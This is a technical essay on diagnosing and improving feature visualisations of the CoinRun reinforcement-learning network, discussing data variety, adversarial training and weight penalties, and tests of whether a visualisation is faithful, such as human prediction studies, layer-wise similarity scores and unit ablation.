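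Freezing the early layers helped even though the early layers trained from scratch looked similar. In the CoinRun network, too, the first layer looked about as good as GoogLeNet's, but the visualisations two layers later looked like clouds. Retraining on more varied data can therefore still be worth trying when the first-layer visualisations look acceptable.

*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020) started from ImageNet weights and retrained all layers on narrower collections, including one of 200,000 celebrity faces. The feature visualisations kept their structure, and those from the top layers showed whole faces. Some face features appeared after only 100 to 600 training images. In the early layers, retraining mostly changed the preferred colours and left the patterns as they were. With small collections of flowers or pets, many channels in the higher layers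 gave nearly identical visualisations.

When a network trained on photographs is retrained on a game, any weights that the game never changes keep their values from the photographs. These weights could put fur or petals into the picture of a unit that only detects saws. Gonthier and colleagues offer a useful check, which is to find the 100 images that activate a channel most strongly before and after retraining, and count how many are in both sets. For one channel that changed from small arches to larger ones, the overlap was 46%. On game frames, a very high overlap would suggest that the unit has hardly adapted to the game.

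Networks can be pretrained without photographs. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images generated by short programs. One program, called dead leaves, covers the canvas with overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes. In the contrastive training task, the network had to recognise altered views of the same image and tell them apart from views of other images. This task requires more vision than jumping over saws does.

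They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top to sort photographs into 100 classes. Accuracy was 11% with an untrained network, 38% with one trained on dead leaves images, 61% with one trained on a mixture of four kinds of synthetic image, and 86% with one trained on real photographs. Baradad and colleagues conclude that synthetic images should be diverse and share some structure with natural ones, but that the most natural-looking ones are not always the best.

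They also ran activation maximisation on the network trained on dead leaves and used the resulting pictures as training images. A second network learned more from these than from dead leaves, scoring 49%. The pictures evidently have some structure, but the score doesn't measure whether a person can read them. No published work appears to have tried either kind of pretraining on a CoinRun network and then repeated the search.

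### What to vary

It is sensible to start by removing the shortcut. Once a test on real frames has identified the few pixels that trigger a saw unit, researchers can add the same pixels to harmless boxes and background walls in the training data. The network then has to use more of the object to recognise a saw.

False alarms must also lower the reward. CoinRun's only reward is the coin, and each step of delay reduces its value by 0.1%. Jumping over a harmless box that resembles a saw might take ten extra steps, which would reduce the reward by about 1%. A network can keep the shortcut despite such a small loss. A penalty for needless jumps, or levels in which the player has to land on the harmless object, would put more pressure on the network to drop the shortcut.

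If random drawings make every saw look different, whatever the saws still have in common becomes the network's new shortcut for recognising danger, so the designer should choose that common feature. To get units that respond to round, toothed outlines, one would keep the outline and randomise its colours, texture and size. Colour deserves particular attention because an agent can learn to follow it instead of shape. In a maze game from the same collection as CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star.

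More frames of the same kind are a poor substitute for varied ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tests on synthetic, non-image data whether a method can pick out the right features. More diverse training conditions raised accuracy from 20% to 100%, while ten times as many samples raised it from 70% to 100%. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because their starting points differ. The paper also finds that reducing noise does not make up for a lack of diversity.

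If the game can't be made visually harder, an extra training task may help. The network could predict the type and outline of every object in the frame, or learn a contrastive task like Baradad's. The CoinRun paper lists added predictive tasks among its open questions, so we don't yet know whether they would fix the cloudy visualisations.

### Checking that the network used the variety

A quick test is to run the original network on the new version of the game before retraining. If it plays about as well as it did on the old version, the changes didn't affect anything it relied on, and retraining will probably leave its features much the same. If its score collapses, as the Jaco arm's did beside a red cube, the changes have disrupted a cue it relied on.

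A network that recovers after retraining may have found another shortcut rather than learned a better cue. To check, one can train a second network on degraded frames, for example with the pixels shuffled inside every 4 by 4 block, which keeps the colours but destroys small shapes. If this network scores as well as one trained on intact frames, the game still doesn't require shape.

Comparing the network's score on 100 training sprites with its score on 100 unseen ones shows whether it has memorised particular drawings, just as the level-count experiment did for layouts. A small difference is reassuring only if the degraded network does badly, because otherwise both sets of sprites may share the same easy cue.

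Comparing pictures is worthwhile only after that, with the same search settings and starting noise for every network. The comparison needs a control trained for equally long on the original game, and several networks of each kind. Gonthier and colleagues found that two runs with identical settings could turn the same channel into quite different detectors, so if a single channel looks clearer after retraining, the improvement may be luck. Matching units by the real frames that activate them is better, as is comparing all the saw units from one kind of training with all those from the other.

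## Adversarial training and weight penalties

Random sprites and noise may have failed on CoinRun because the network could still rely on its shortcuts. Adversarial training is harsher because it finds, for every training image, the small change that most increases the current network's error, and then trains on the altered image. Weight penalties and smaller initial weights add almost no computation, but they mainly address the weights left over from initialisation.

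### The worst small change

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the budget, which is the greatest length $\delta$ may have. The inner maximum uses the same kind of gradient steps as activation maximisation, with the loss as the target. Whenever $\delta$ grows longer than $\varepsilon$, the program scales it back. This attack usually takes about seven steps, so each weight update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also tests a one-step attack, which needs only two.

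For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ and labels $y = \pm 1$, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change points along $w$, against the correct label, and the usual logistic loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x\,+\,\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}\big).$$

The worst input change of length $\varepsilon$ alters the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. A random change of the same length typically alters it by only about $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which is 111 times less for a CoinRun frame, where $d = 12{,}288$. Because $\lVert w\rVert$ includes the weights on inputs that never vary in training, adversarial training shrinks those weights, while ordinary gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

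How we measure the length of $\delta$ also matters. In the earlier example, a linear unit had ten learned weights of 1 and 12,000 leftover weights of about 0.01. Under Euclidean length (L2), the learned weights have a norm of 3.2 and the leftovers 1.1. If the budget instead limits each pixel value separately (L∞), the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10 for the learned weights and 96 for the leftovers. In this example, an L2 budget therefore acts mostly on the learned shortcut, and an L∞ budget mostly on the leftovers.

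A similar calculation gives the L2 budget needed to break a shortcut. Suppose a unit recognises saws by $n$ pixel values that each differ by $c$ between a frame with a saw and one without. The two frames are $c\sqrt{n}$ apart in those values, so even the best classifier that uses only them fails once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $c\sqrt{n}/2$. With $c = 0.5$, this limit is 0.87 for a shortcut of four pixels in three colours and 3.5 for a whole saw of 8 by 8 pixels. A budget between the two should make the shortcut useless but leave the saw recognisable.

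### Robust photograph classifiers

The main evidence that adversarial training improves visualisations comes from networks trained on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". Each attack took seven steps and could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that size alters each colour value by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

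| Training set | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Engstrom and colleagues then maximised units in the layer just before the outputs, starting from noise or photographs and using 200 plain gradient steps with no jitter, penalty or Fourier coefficients. The standard networks often produced images that still looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. The robust networks produced recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starts. The test photographs that most activated the unit also contained that feature. The researchers could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph by stopping a search early.

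The pictures were judged by eye, but the difference between the standard and robust networks held for randomly chosen units. On Restricted ImageNet, both ResNets were trained with the same data augmentation and weight penalty, so a penalty of that strength was evidently not enough to make the standard network's pictures readable.

Another of their experiments tests how networks respond to images far from the training data. They changed one photograph until its activations in the same layer matched those of another. With a standard network, the changed photograph could match the target's activations while looking almost the same as before. With a robust network, it came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class absent from training or was a structured random pattern. So training against tiny changes can affect the network's response to very different images. No theorem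 guarantees this, and a CoinRun user needs this result to hold for their network more than any other, because the clouds differ from every game frame by much more than the changes normally allowed in adversarial training.

Engstrom and colleagues also argue against penalties and other constraints on the search. These build in assumptions about what images should look like, and their effect is hard to separate from the network's. If the assumption is built in during training instead, the picture shows what the trained network responds to. The budget is still a human assumption, as they acknowledge, but training has made it part of the network.

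### Smaller images and simpler tasks

CIFAR-10 contains photographs from ten classes, and at 32 by 32 pixels they are closer to game frames in size. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a network on them with an L2 budget of 0.5, then generated pictures by maximising class outputs for 60 steps. The pictures had an Inception Score of 7.5, compared with 11.2 for real training images and 9.2 for BigGAN, a specialised image generator. The score is higher when another classifier confidently assigns each picture to a class and the pictures cover a variety of classes.

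The Inception Score probably overstates the quality of these images. It is computed with a classifier, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. On ImageNet their method beat BigGAN on Inception Score, 259 to 233, but did much worse on FID, with 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). The searches also began from random images with the average colours and correlations of the chosen class, so some of the broad structure came from the starting images.

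CIFAR-10 is small, but its photographs are still varied. Networks trained only to tell horses from zebras, apples from oranges, or summer from winter provided a narrower test. With an L2 budget of 5, maximising the other class generally changed the right things in a photograph, such as stripes or the colour of fruit. With an L∞ budget, turning zebras into horses failed, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky.

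Santurkar and colleagues warn that a network may learn little about objects if the task is too simple, leaving the method with nothing meaningful to add to the image. They suggest a richer, harder dataset. Their warning agrees with the CoinRun team's view that the game requires little visual skill, and it is the main reason to doubt that adversarial training alone would fix the clouds. Training against small image changes can make a four-pixel shortcut useless, but a large patch of sky is still recognisable after any such change.

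The L2 budgets in this work grow roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values. Scaling the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 to a CoinRun frame gives 1, just above the 0.87 needed in the saw example. The exact value may not matter much, since CIFAR-10 networks trained with budgets of 0.5 and 1 gave almost the same results.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why it should make a network especially insensitive to changes that leave the data. Srinivas and Bordt, with their co-author Lakkaraju, explain this using a related method that penalises the squared gradient of the output. That penalty splits into two parts,

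$$\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2 = \lVert\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f\rVert^2,$$

one along the data and one leaving it. The network needs the first part to tell the classes apart, so reducing it too far costs accuracy. The second part does nothing for the task, so training can reduce it freely.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks trained in several ways and to different degrees of robustness. An autoencoder estimated which small changes stay within the data. To judge the gradients, they used a diffusion model to estimate how to change each image to make it more probable, and measured how similar that direction looked to the network's gradient. The results fell into three ranges:

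- **Weak robustness:** The network is accurate but more sensitive to changes that leave the data than to changes within it. Its gradients look like noise.
- **Intermediate robustness:** Sensitivity to changes that leave the data has dropped, while sensitivity within the data is about the same. The gradients look most like real image structure here.
- **Excessive robustness:** Sensitivity within the data drops too. Accuracy falls steeply, and the gradients become less meaningful again.

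The pattern held across the kinds of robust training compared on CIFAR-10. A larger budget is therefore not always better, and a loss of accuracy is a warning sign. The gradient penalty is also an alternative to a seven-step attack that takes less computation. *MAGIC* (2022) similarly uses a low budget to keep a classifier accurate while still generating images from it, but it also relies on a generative model to narrow the search.

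Srinivas and Bordt expect the gradient of an ideal classifier to highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the answer. In CoinRun, those parts would include the whole saw and exclude background scenery. But this account has not been rigorously proved for trained networks. The measurements also concern gradients of class outputs at real photographs, so they don't show how a hidden unit's gradient behaves after hundreds of optimisation steps have moved the image away from the data.

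### Weight penalties and smaller initial weights

If leftover weights cause the clouds, one can shrink them directly. Melamed and colleagues proved two results for the same two-layer network as in their theorem on large off-data gradients. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, then with high probability

$$\left\lVert \Pi_{P^\perp}\nabla_x N(x_0)\right\rVert \le \beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}.$$

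For a CoinRun-sized input with 12,000 off-data directions and half the neurons active, the standard $\beta$ of 0.009 gives a limit of about 1. Making the initial weights 157 times smaller brings the limit below $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.009$, the size expected of a network that needs a large change in its input to alter its answer.

The second result covers an L2 penalty, which adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. Each update of size $\eta$ then multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $T$ updates the limit becomes

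$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the leftovers shrink by a factor of 157 in about 100,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and $\lambda = 0.0001$, a million updates shrink them by only 5%. If the penalty is part of the loss and the optimiser is Adam, a weight with no other gradient moves towards zero by roughly the learning rate at each update, so even a weak penalty can clear it quickly. Some versions of Adam apply the decay separately from the gradient, so the weight shrinks as slowly as it does under plain gradient descent.

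A weight penalty also shrinks the weights on patterns that are rare but not absent. In a linear model with squared error, a component of the data with variance $s^2$ keeps the fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ of the weight it would otherwise have. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a common component with variance 0.1 keeps 99% of its weight, while a rare one with variance 0.0001 keeps 9%. Smaller initial weights would not reduce the weight on the rare component, because training creates that weight.

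Melamed and colleagues tested the remedies on small problems. In one, they reduced handwritten digits to their 32 strongest components and trained three-layer networks on them, dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors. They measured how far an attack had to move each of 200 inputs to change its classification. Smaller initial weights increased this distance for changes outside the space spanned by the 32 components, but hardly affected it for changes within that space. In a toy problem with seven points on a line, smaller initial weights and a weight penalty also worked on a five-layer network with all layers trained.

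This result is clean, but it concerns classification boundaries, and nobody seems to have checked whether pictures of hidden units improve. The proofs don't cover convolutions or curved data. In CoinRun, the leftovers are probably in layers 2a and 2b, so shrinking only the first layer's initial weights would miss them. Dividing the initial weights by 10 in all eight layers makes the output $10^8$ times smaller, ignoring biases, and training may never start. It is safer to shrink only the weights in 2a and 2b, or to use a penalty throughout.

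### Robust game-playing networks

The CoinRun team tried adversarial training only briefly and reported no budget or number of steps, so their lack of success is weak evidence against the method. There seem to be no available pictures of hidden units from an adversarially trained game-playing network. Several studies have examined how such training changes the sensitivity of Atari networks, but their results are less encouraging than those from work on photographs.

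*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports that adversarially trained policies share directions of high sensitivity with ordinary ones. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maps the sensitive pixels and finds that the weaknesses persist after adversarial training but move to other parts of the frame and form tighter clusters. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from frame to frame in adversarially trained policies than in ordinary ones.

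A third study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), computed the smallest changes that fool each network and found that, after adversarial training, these changes consist more of low frequencies. Smooth clouds are low-frequency patterns, so adversarial training could remove static from a game network's pictures but leave the clouds, or even strengthen them. All three studies measure the policy as a whole, so hidden units might behave differently.

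### When a different network will do

As with retraining on more varied data, any clearer pictures describe the new network. They reveal less about the original network the more thoroughly retraining removes its shortcut. Suppose the original network's saw unit responds to four pixels, and robust training replaces it with a unit that needs the whole outline. The new picture may be clear and correct, but it would mislead anyone who used it to explain the original unit.

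For a network already in use, real frames or a constrained search are therefore safer. The objection no longer applies if the robust network plays well enough to replace it. A researcher who wants to know what causes the clouds needs to compare the two networks.

Distillation trains a new network to copy the outputs of an old one. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) applies it to game-playing policies, adding a penalty on input gradients to make them easier to interpret. A distilled copy can choose the same actions as the original on ordinary frames but recognise objects by different means. Comparing the two networks' rare mistakes is a better test for this than measuring their average agreement. For example, the original CoinRun network briefly mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin, and a copy that does not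 make the same mistake probably has a different coin detector.

### An experiment on CoinRun

A game frame has no correct label for an attack to work against. One solution is to add a term to the usual reinforcement-learning loss that penalises the largest change in the network's own outputs:

$$\kappa \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x)\,\Vert\,\pi(x+\delta)\big) + \big(V(x+\delta)-V(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

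where $\pi$ is the policy, $V$ the value function and $\kappa$ the strength of the term. The attack has to start from a small random $\delta$, because both parts have zero gradient at $\delta = 0$. It should also leave the velocity squares alone. If a square covers 3 by 3 pixels, a change of length 1 can shift its shade by about a fifth of the full range, which would teach the network to distrust information it needs.

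The following networks would separate the suspected causes. Each row needs at least three random starts, and all the networks need the same architecture and number of game frames.

| Training | Settings | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | As in 2020 | Baseline |
| Smaller initial weights | Layers 2a and 2b divided by 10 | Leftover weights |
| L2 weight penalty | Three strengths, all layers | Leftover weights and rare patterns |
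| Random changes | Same lengths as the L2 attacks | Whether the attack matters or only the distance |
| L2 attack | Budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 | Small shortcuts |
| L∞ attack | 0.01 per pixel value | Many small weights |

Before making pictures, one should record how many unseen levels each network completes, how much of its gradient lies in directions within the data, and how much lies outside them. One should also paste the original network's saw shortcut into harmless frames. If the robust network's saw unit still responds to it, the budget was too small. If the robust network completes far fewer levels than the original, the budget was too large.

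The searches for every network should then start from the same noise and the same real frames, and run without jitter, penalties or Fourier coefficients. If smaller initial weights alone produce recognisable objects, weights left over from initialisation were the main cause. If only training with the L2 attack produces them, shortcuts are the more likely cause. If every network still gives clouds even though the shortcut no longer works, the game probably doesn't require features that would produce a readable picture, as Rupprecht and colleagues suggested for Atari.

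A failure of adversarial training on CoinRun would be hard to interpret without a comparison case where the method should work. Training the same small architecture on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5, would provide one. If the adversarially trained network gives no better visualisations, the architecture or the code is at fault. If its visualisations are better, retraining on only two of the ten classes would show whether the improvement persists on a simpler task.

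## Checking whether a clearer picture is a true one

A remedy that turns a cloud into something like a saw has not necessarily revealed what the unit responds to, because the saw could come from a penalty or a generator. There are three things "repair" can mean: that people recognise the picture, that it lets them predict how the unit responds to real inputs, or that it lets them predict what goes wrong when the unit is removed. Each claim needs its own test:

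| Claim | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People recognise the picture | Someone who doesn't know the unit names what the picture shows, with pictures from an untrained network mixed in | The object can come from the constraint |
| The picture predicts responses | Someone who has seen only the picture chooses which of two real frames activates the unit more | Correlated objects can produce right answers for the wrong reason |
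| The picture predicts behaviour | A researcher removes the unit and counts the failures the picture implies | Other units can do the same job |

Most of the evidence for the remedies concerns recognition, including the 2026 ratings of EnergyDPS pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether reference images help people predict how GoogLeNet's channels respond. Participants saw images that activate a channel strongly and, in most conditions, others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel more. The references were either real photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and participants who saw no references scored close to that.

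| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |

The synthetic images contain information about the hidden channels, but real photographs contain more. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with real photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

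These accuracies are upper limits because the two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the channel's range, and most real decisions are less clear-cut. Real references may also have an advantage because the photographs in the questions are real too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a network handles real inputs. That is a good answer for studying ordinary play, but a weaker one for learning what happens when the game changes.

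The experiments also suggest that a picture's appeal is a poor guide to its usefulness. Participants were only slightly more accurate on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked for their readable pictures than on random channels, and the difference was not statistically significant. When participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were, their ratings varied widely and were neutral on average.

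### Finding the part that matters

Someone can choose the right photograph without knowing which part of it matters. In most such questions, the right photograph would be the same for a unit that detects dogs' eyes as for one that detects whole dog faces. Synthetic images are supposed to distinguish these cases.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. Each kind of reference image had 50 online participants:

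| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Real photographs, a mixture of real and synthetic, or photographs blurred except for the important patch | 66–67% |

The synthetic images raised scores by about eight percentage points, but no more than the other references did. The pattern was the same when the two lead researchers took the test. People scored 60% without references because they can often guess the important part from the photograph alone, so scores with references should be compared with 60% rather than 50%.

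This is strong evidence against assuming that synthetic images reveal causes better than real ones do, but it doesn't show that they never do. A 90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel photograph, so it may be too large to isolate an eye from the face around it.

Synthetic images can also show how a unit responds to unfamiliar inputs, which matters if the game's appearance may change. Neither experiment tests this use, since both use photographs of the kind the network was trained on. Even the CoinRun clouds may be true pictures in this sense, because they would show that a unit responds strongly to broad patches of pure colour. One could check by painting part of a cloud into the background of a real frame. If the unit responds and the value function changes, the cloud has revealed a possible mistake that ordinary frames might never show.

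### Running the tests on a game

Both tests can be run on a game network with a few changes. Scaled to a CoinRun frame, the square would be 26 pixels wide and could cover a layer 2b unit's whole 24-pixel receptive field, so squares of 4 to 8 pixels are more suitable.

The colour of the square also matters. Dai and colleagues found that some robot-arm networks misidentified a blurred patch as the target. They fixed this by filling the covered area from an average of many frames, which roughly matches the network's usual input there.

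Ordinary frames may not distinguish a coin detector from a wall detector, so the test should also include frames from edited levels that show coins without walls or walls without coins.

The person answering should not have made or selected the picture. With 100 independent questions, random guessing gets 59 or more right less than 5% of the time. As a baseline, a second person answers the same questions without seeing the picture.

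### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, introduced a check that needs no human judges. If a synthetic picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as real cats do on the way to the output. The check compares three similarities in each layer $\ell$: between real images of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), between real images of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and between the synthetic picture and real images of its class ($s_{\text{syn}}$). The score is

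$$S_\ell = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of real cats as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the average similarity is 0.6 between photographs of the same class, 0.2 between photographs of different classes, and 0.25 between the picture and the cat photographs, the score is 0.125.

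Geirhos and colleagues applied this to GoogLeNet's class outputs, because it is clear what those units should detect. They made ten pictures for each of ten randomly chosen classes. To measure how similar two images were at a given layer, they ranked the layer's neurons from least to most active for each image and compared the rankings. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

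Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the synthetic pictures' low scores. The team also tested photographs from a collection with no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in that collection resembled one another much more than the synthetic pictures resembled real images.

The result is less damaging for early layers than for middle ones, because a picture of a cat can have odd colours and edges and still show the right ears. GoogLeNet's middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, so a good picture of a cat should match real cats in those layers.

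A picture can score highly and still misrepresent what a unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score highly but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. The same could happen with coins and walls.

For a hidden CoinRun unit, patches that strongly activate it can replace the images of the same class, and patches that barely activate it can replace the images of other classes. All the patches should be centred on the unit's receptive field. For a unit in layer 2b, the comparison covers 5,184 activations in layer 1a and 800 in layer 2a. If the search has left the training data in the way suggested earlier, the clouds should score close to 0 in layer 2a. It is best to leave out layers where the two reference similarities are almost equal,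 because dividing by a tiny difference makes the score unstable. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the difference was below 0.01.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search finds only the highest point of a unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues proved how little that guarantees. Suppose a user knows the images $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ that activate a unit $f$ most and least, and the two activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The simplest prediction for any other image is the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no cleverer rule $D$ can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit $f$, there is a unit $f'$ with the same two images and activations such that

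$$\max_x \left|f'(x) - D(x)\right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Two units that each take a single pixel as input show why. The pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second unit's activation rises to 1 by the time the brightness reaches 0.5, and stays there. Black gives the lowest activation and white the highest for both units, but at mid-grey the first is at 0 and the second is at 1. Similarly, two units that detect saws could have the same picture even though only one responds to a half-hidden saw.

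The theorem holds for neural networks, and even for functions that only increase. Exact prediction is guaranteed only in trivial cases, such as a linear function of one input. A linear unit with several inputs can also be ambiguous when the pixels have fixed bounds. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make such a unit predictable again, which supports using one on a nearly linear unit.

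The proof shows that a misleading twin exists, but not how often training produces one, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open question. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so many units in GoogLeNet evidently behave roughly as their pictures suggest, but the user can't know in advance which ones. Narrow data probably make this problem worse, because training leaves more of the network's possible responses undetermined.

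Simpler units may be easier to predict, though the evidence is preliminary. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did better on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps of a search that started from a real photograph (a rank correlation of −0.36). But people's prediction scores were not related to how far the whole search strayed from a straight line.

Real examples have the same theoretical limit, since two units can respond most strongly to the same ten frames but respond differently to the next one. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on real photographs hardly changes. They recommend using feature visualisation to suggest explanations and other methods to confirm them.

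### Removing the unit

Removing a unit tests whether the network uses it in the way the picture suggests. To remove a CoinRun feature with direction $v$ among the 32 channels of layer 2b, the team multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2},$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice, this was almost the same as cutting one channel's connections. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network lost to each cause:

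| Network and game | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits mostly caused the failures that the features' labels imply. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, probably in part because enemies can change direction. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such selective failures.

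The last row shows how much the saw edit missed. Making saws invisible raised losses to saws by 31.8 percentage points, but removing the saw feature raised them by only 12.4, about 39% as much. The team repeated the edit and reached about 50% of the effect of invisible saws before the network's other abilities suffered.

These edits confirmed labels based on real frames. To test a synthetic picture the same way, the researcher should write down the expected failures before making the edit. For instance, if the picture of a supposed coin unit mainly shows a wall, removing the unit should change how the agent behaves at walls without coins. As a control, the researcher can remove a different channel with similar average activity.

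A poor picture can also belong to an important unit. Dai and colleagues removed a filter with a near-black picture from a Jaco network trained with random colours, and the success rate fell from 81% to 72%. The 81% probably comes from tests with noisy images, because arms of this type reached 99% of targets on clean ones. The difference is about 11 of the 125 targets tested, so its exact size is uncertain. The black picture may have been correct, since a filter with mostly negative weights and a positive bias is most active on a black image.

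The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit does nothing because removing it has no effect. Removing any single channel barely affected the networks for the other arm, Fetch, which had an easier task. If several units do the same job, their importance may become clear only when the researcher removes them all together.

Setting a unit to zero can cause problems if the unit is normally never at zero, because the next layer then receives unfamiliar input. For this reason, when Dai and colleagues tested their networks' memory, they recommended holding it at its average value rather than at zero. The same precaution makes sense for a convolutional channel that is active in nearly every frame.

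### A feature with a known answer

All of these tests are easier to interpret if the procedure has already found a feature that the researcher planted. On CoinRun, one could add two small symbols to the background, such as a cross to the left of a ring, and reward the network for jumping when they appear in that order but not in the reverse order. Both pairs should appear at random places, so that the network can't infer the order from other objects.

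If each symbol is 4 pixels wide and the gap between them is 15 pixels, the pair is 23 pixels wide. That fits inside the 24-pixel receptive field of a neuron in layer 2b, but a neuron in layer 2a has a 16-pixel field, which can't cover both symbols. Testing the trained network on real frames can show whether any unit in layer 2b distinguishes the two orders. If none does, the network may combine the symbols in a later layer, and the search should target a unit there.

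Someone who doesn't know which symbols were used should then try to identify them from the synthetic picture. With eight possible pairs, a random guess is right one time in eight, so the test needs several networks with different pairs. If the procedure can't recover a planted pair that the network clearly uses, a cloud for any other unit is weak evidence about that unit.

### A checklist

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

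1. **Compare the activation with real inputs.** Record the unit's activation on the finished picture and on the strongest of a few thousand real frames. A much lower value suggests that the search failed or the constraint was too strong. A much higher value suggests that the picture has left the training data. In an adversarially trained network that Geirhos and colleagues examined, the two ranges were closer together than in an ordinary one, and a few photographs slightly outscored the synthetic pictures.
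2. **Repeat the search from about ten random starts.** Mix the results with pictures of seven other units, and ask someone to group those that show the same unit. If all eight units give similar pictures, the agreement comes from the method. If one unit gives several distinct pictures, it may respond to several things, and each picture needs its own checks.
3. **Measure the layer-by-layer similarity.** Use real patches that activate the unit strongly and weakly as the two reference points. A score near 0 in the layer just before the unit is a warning, even if the picture looks convincing.
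4. **Remove the unit.** Write down which failures should increase, then compare the result with the removal of another channel. If nothing changes, remove other units that respond to the same object as well.
5. **Plant a known feature.** Train a separate copy of the network with the planted symbols, and use exactly the same search settings as for the original. Tuning the settings until the symbols appear would defeat the purpose, so any tuning needs a different pair of symbols from the final test.
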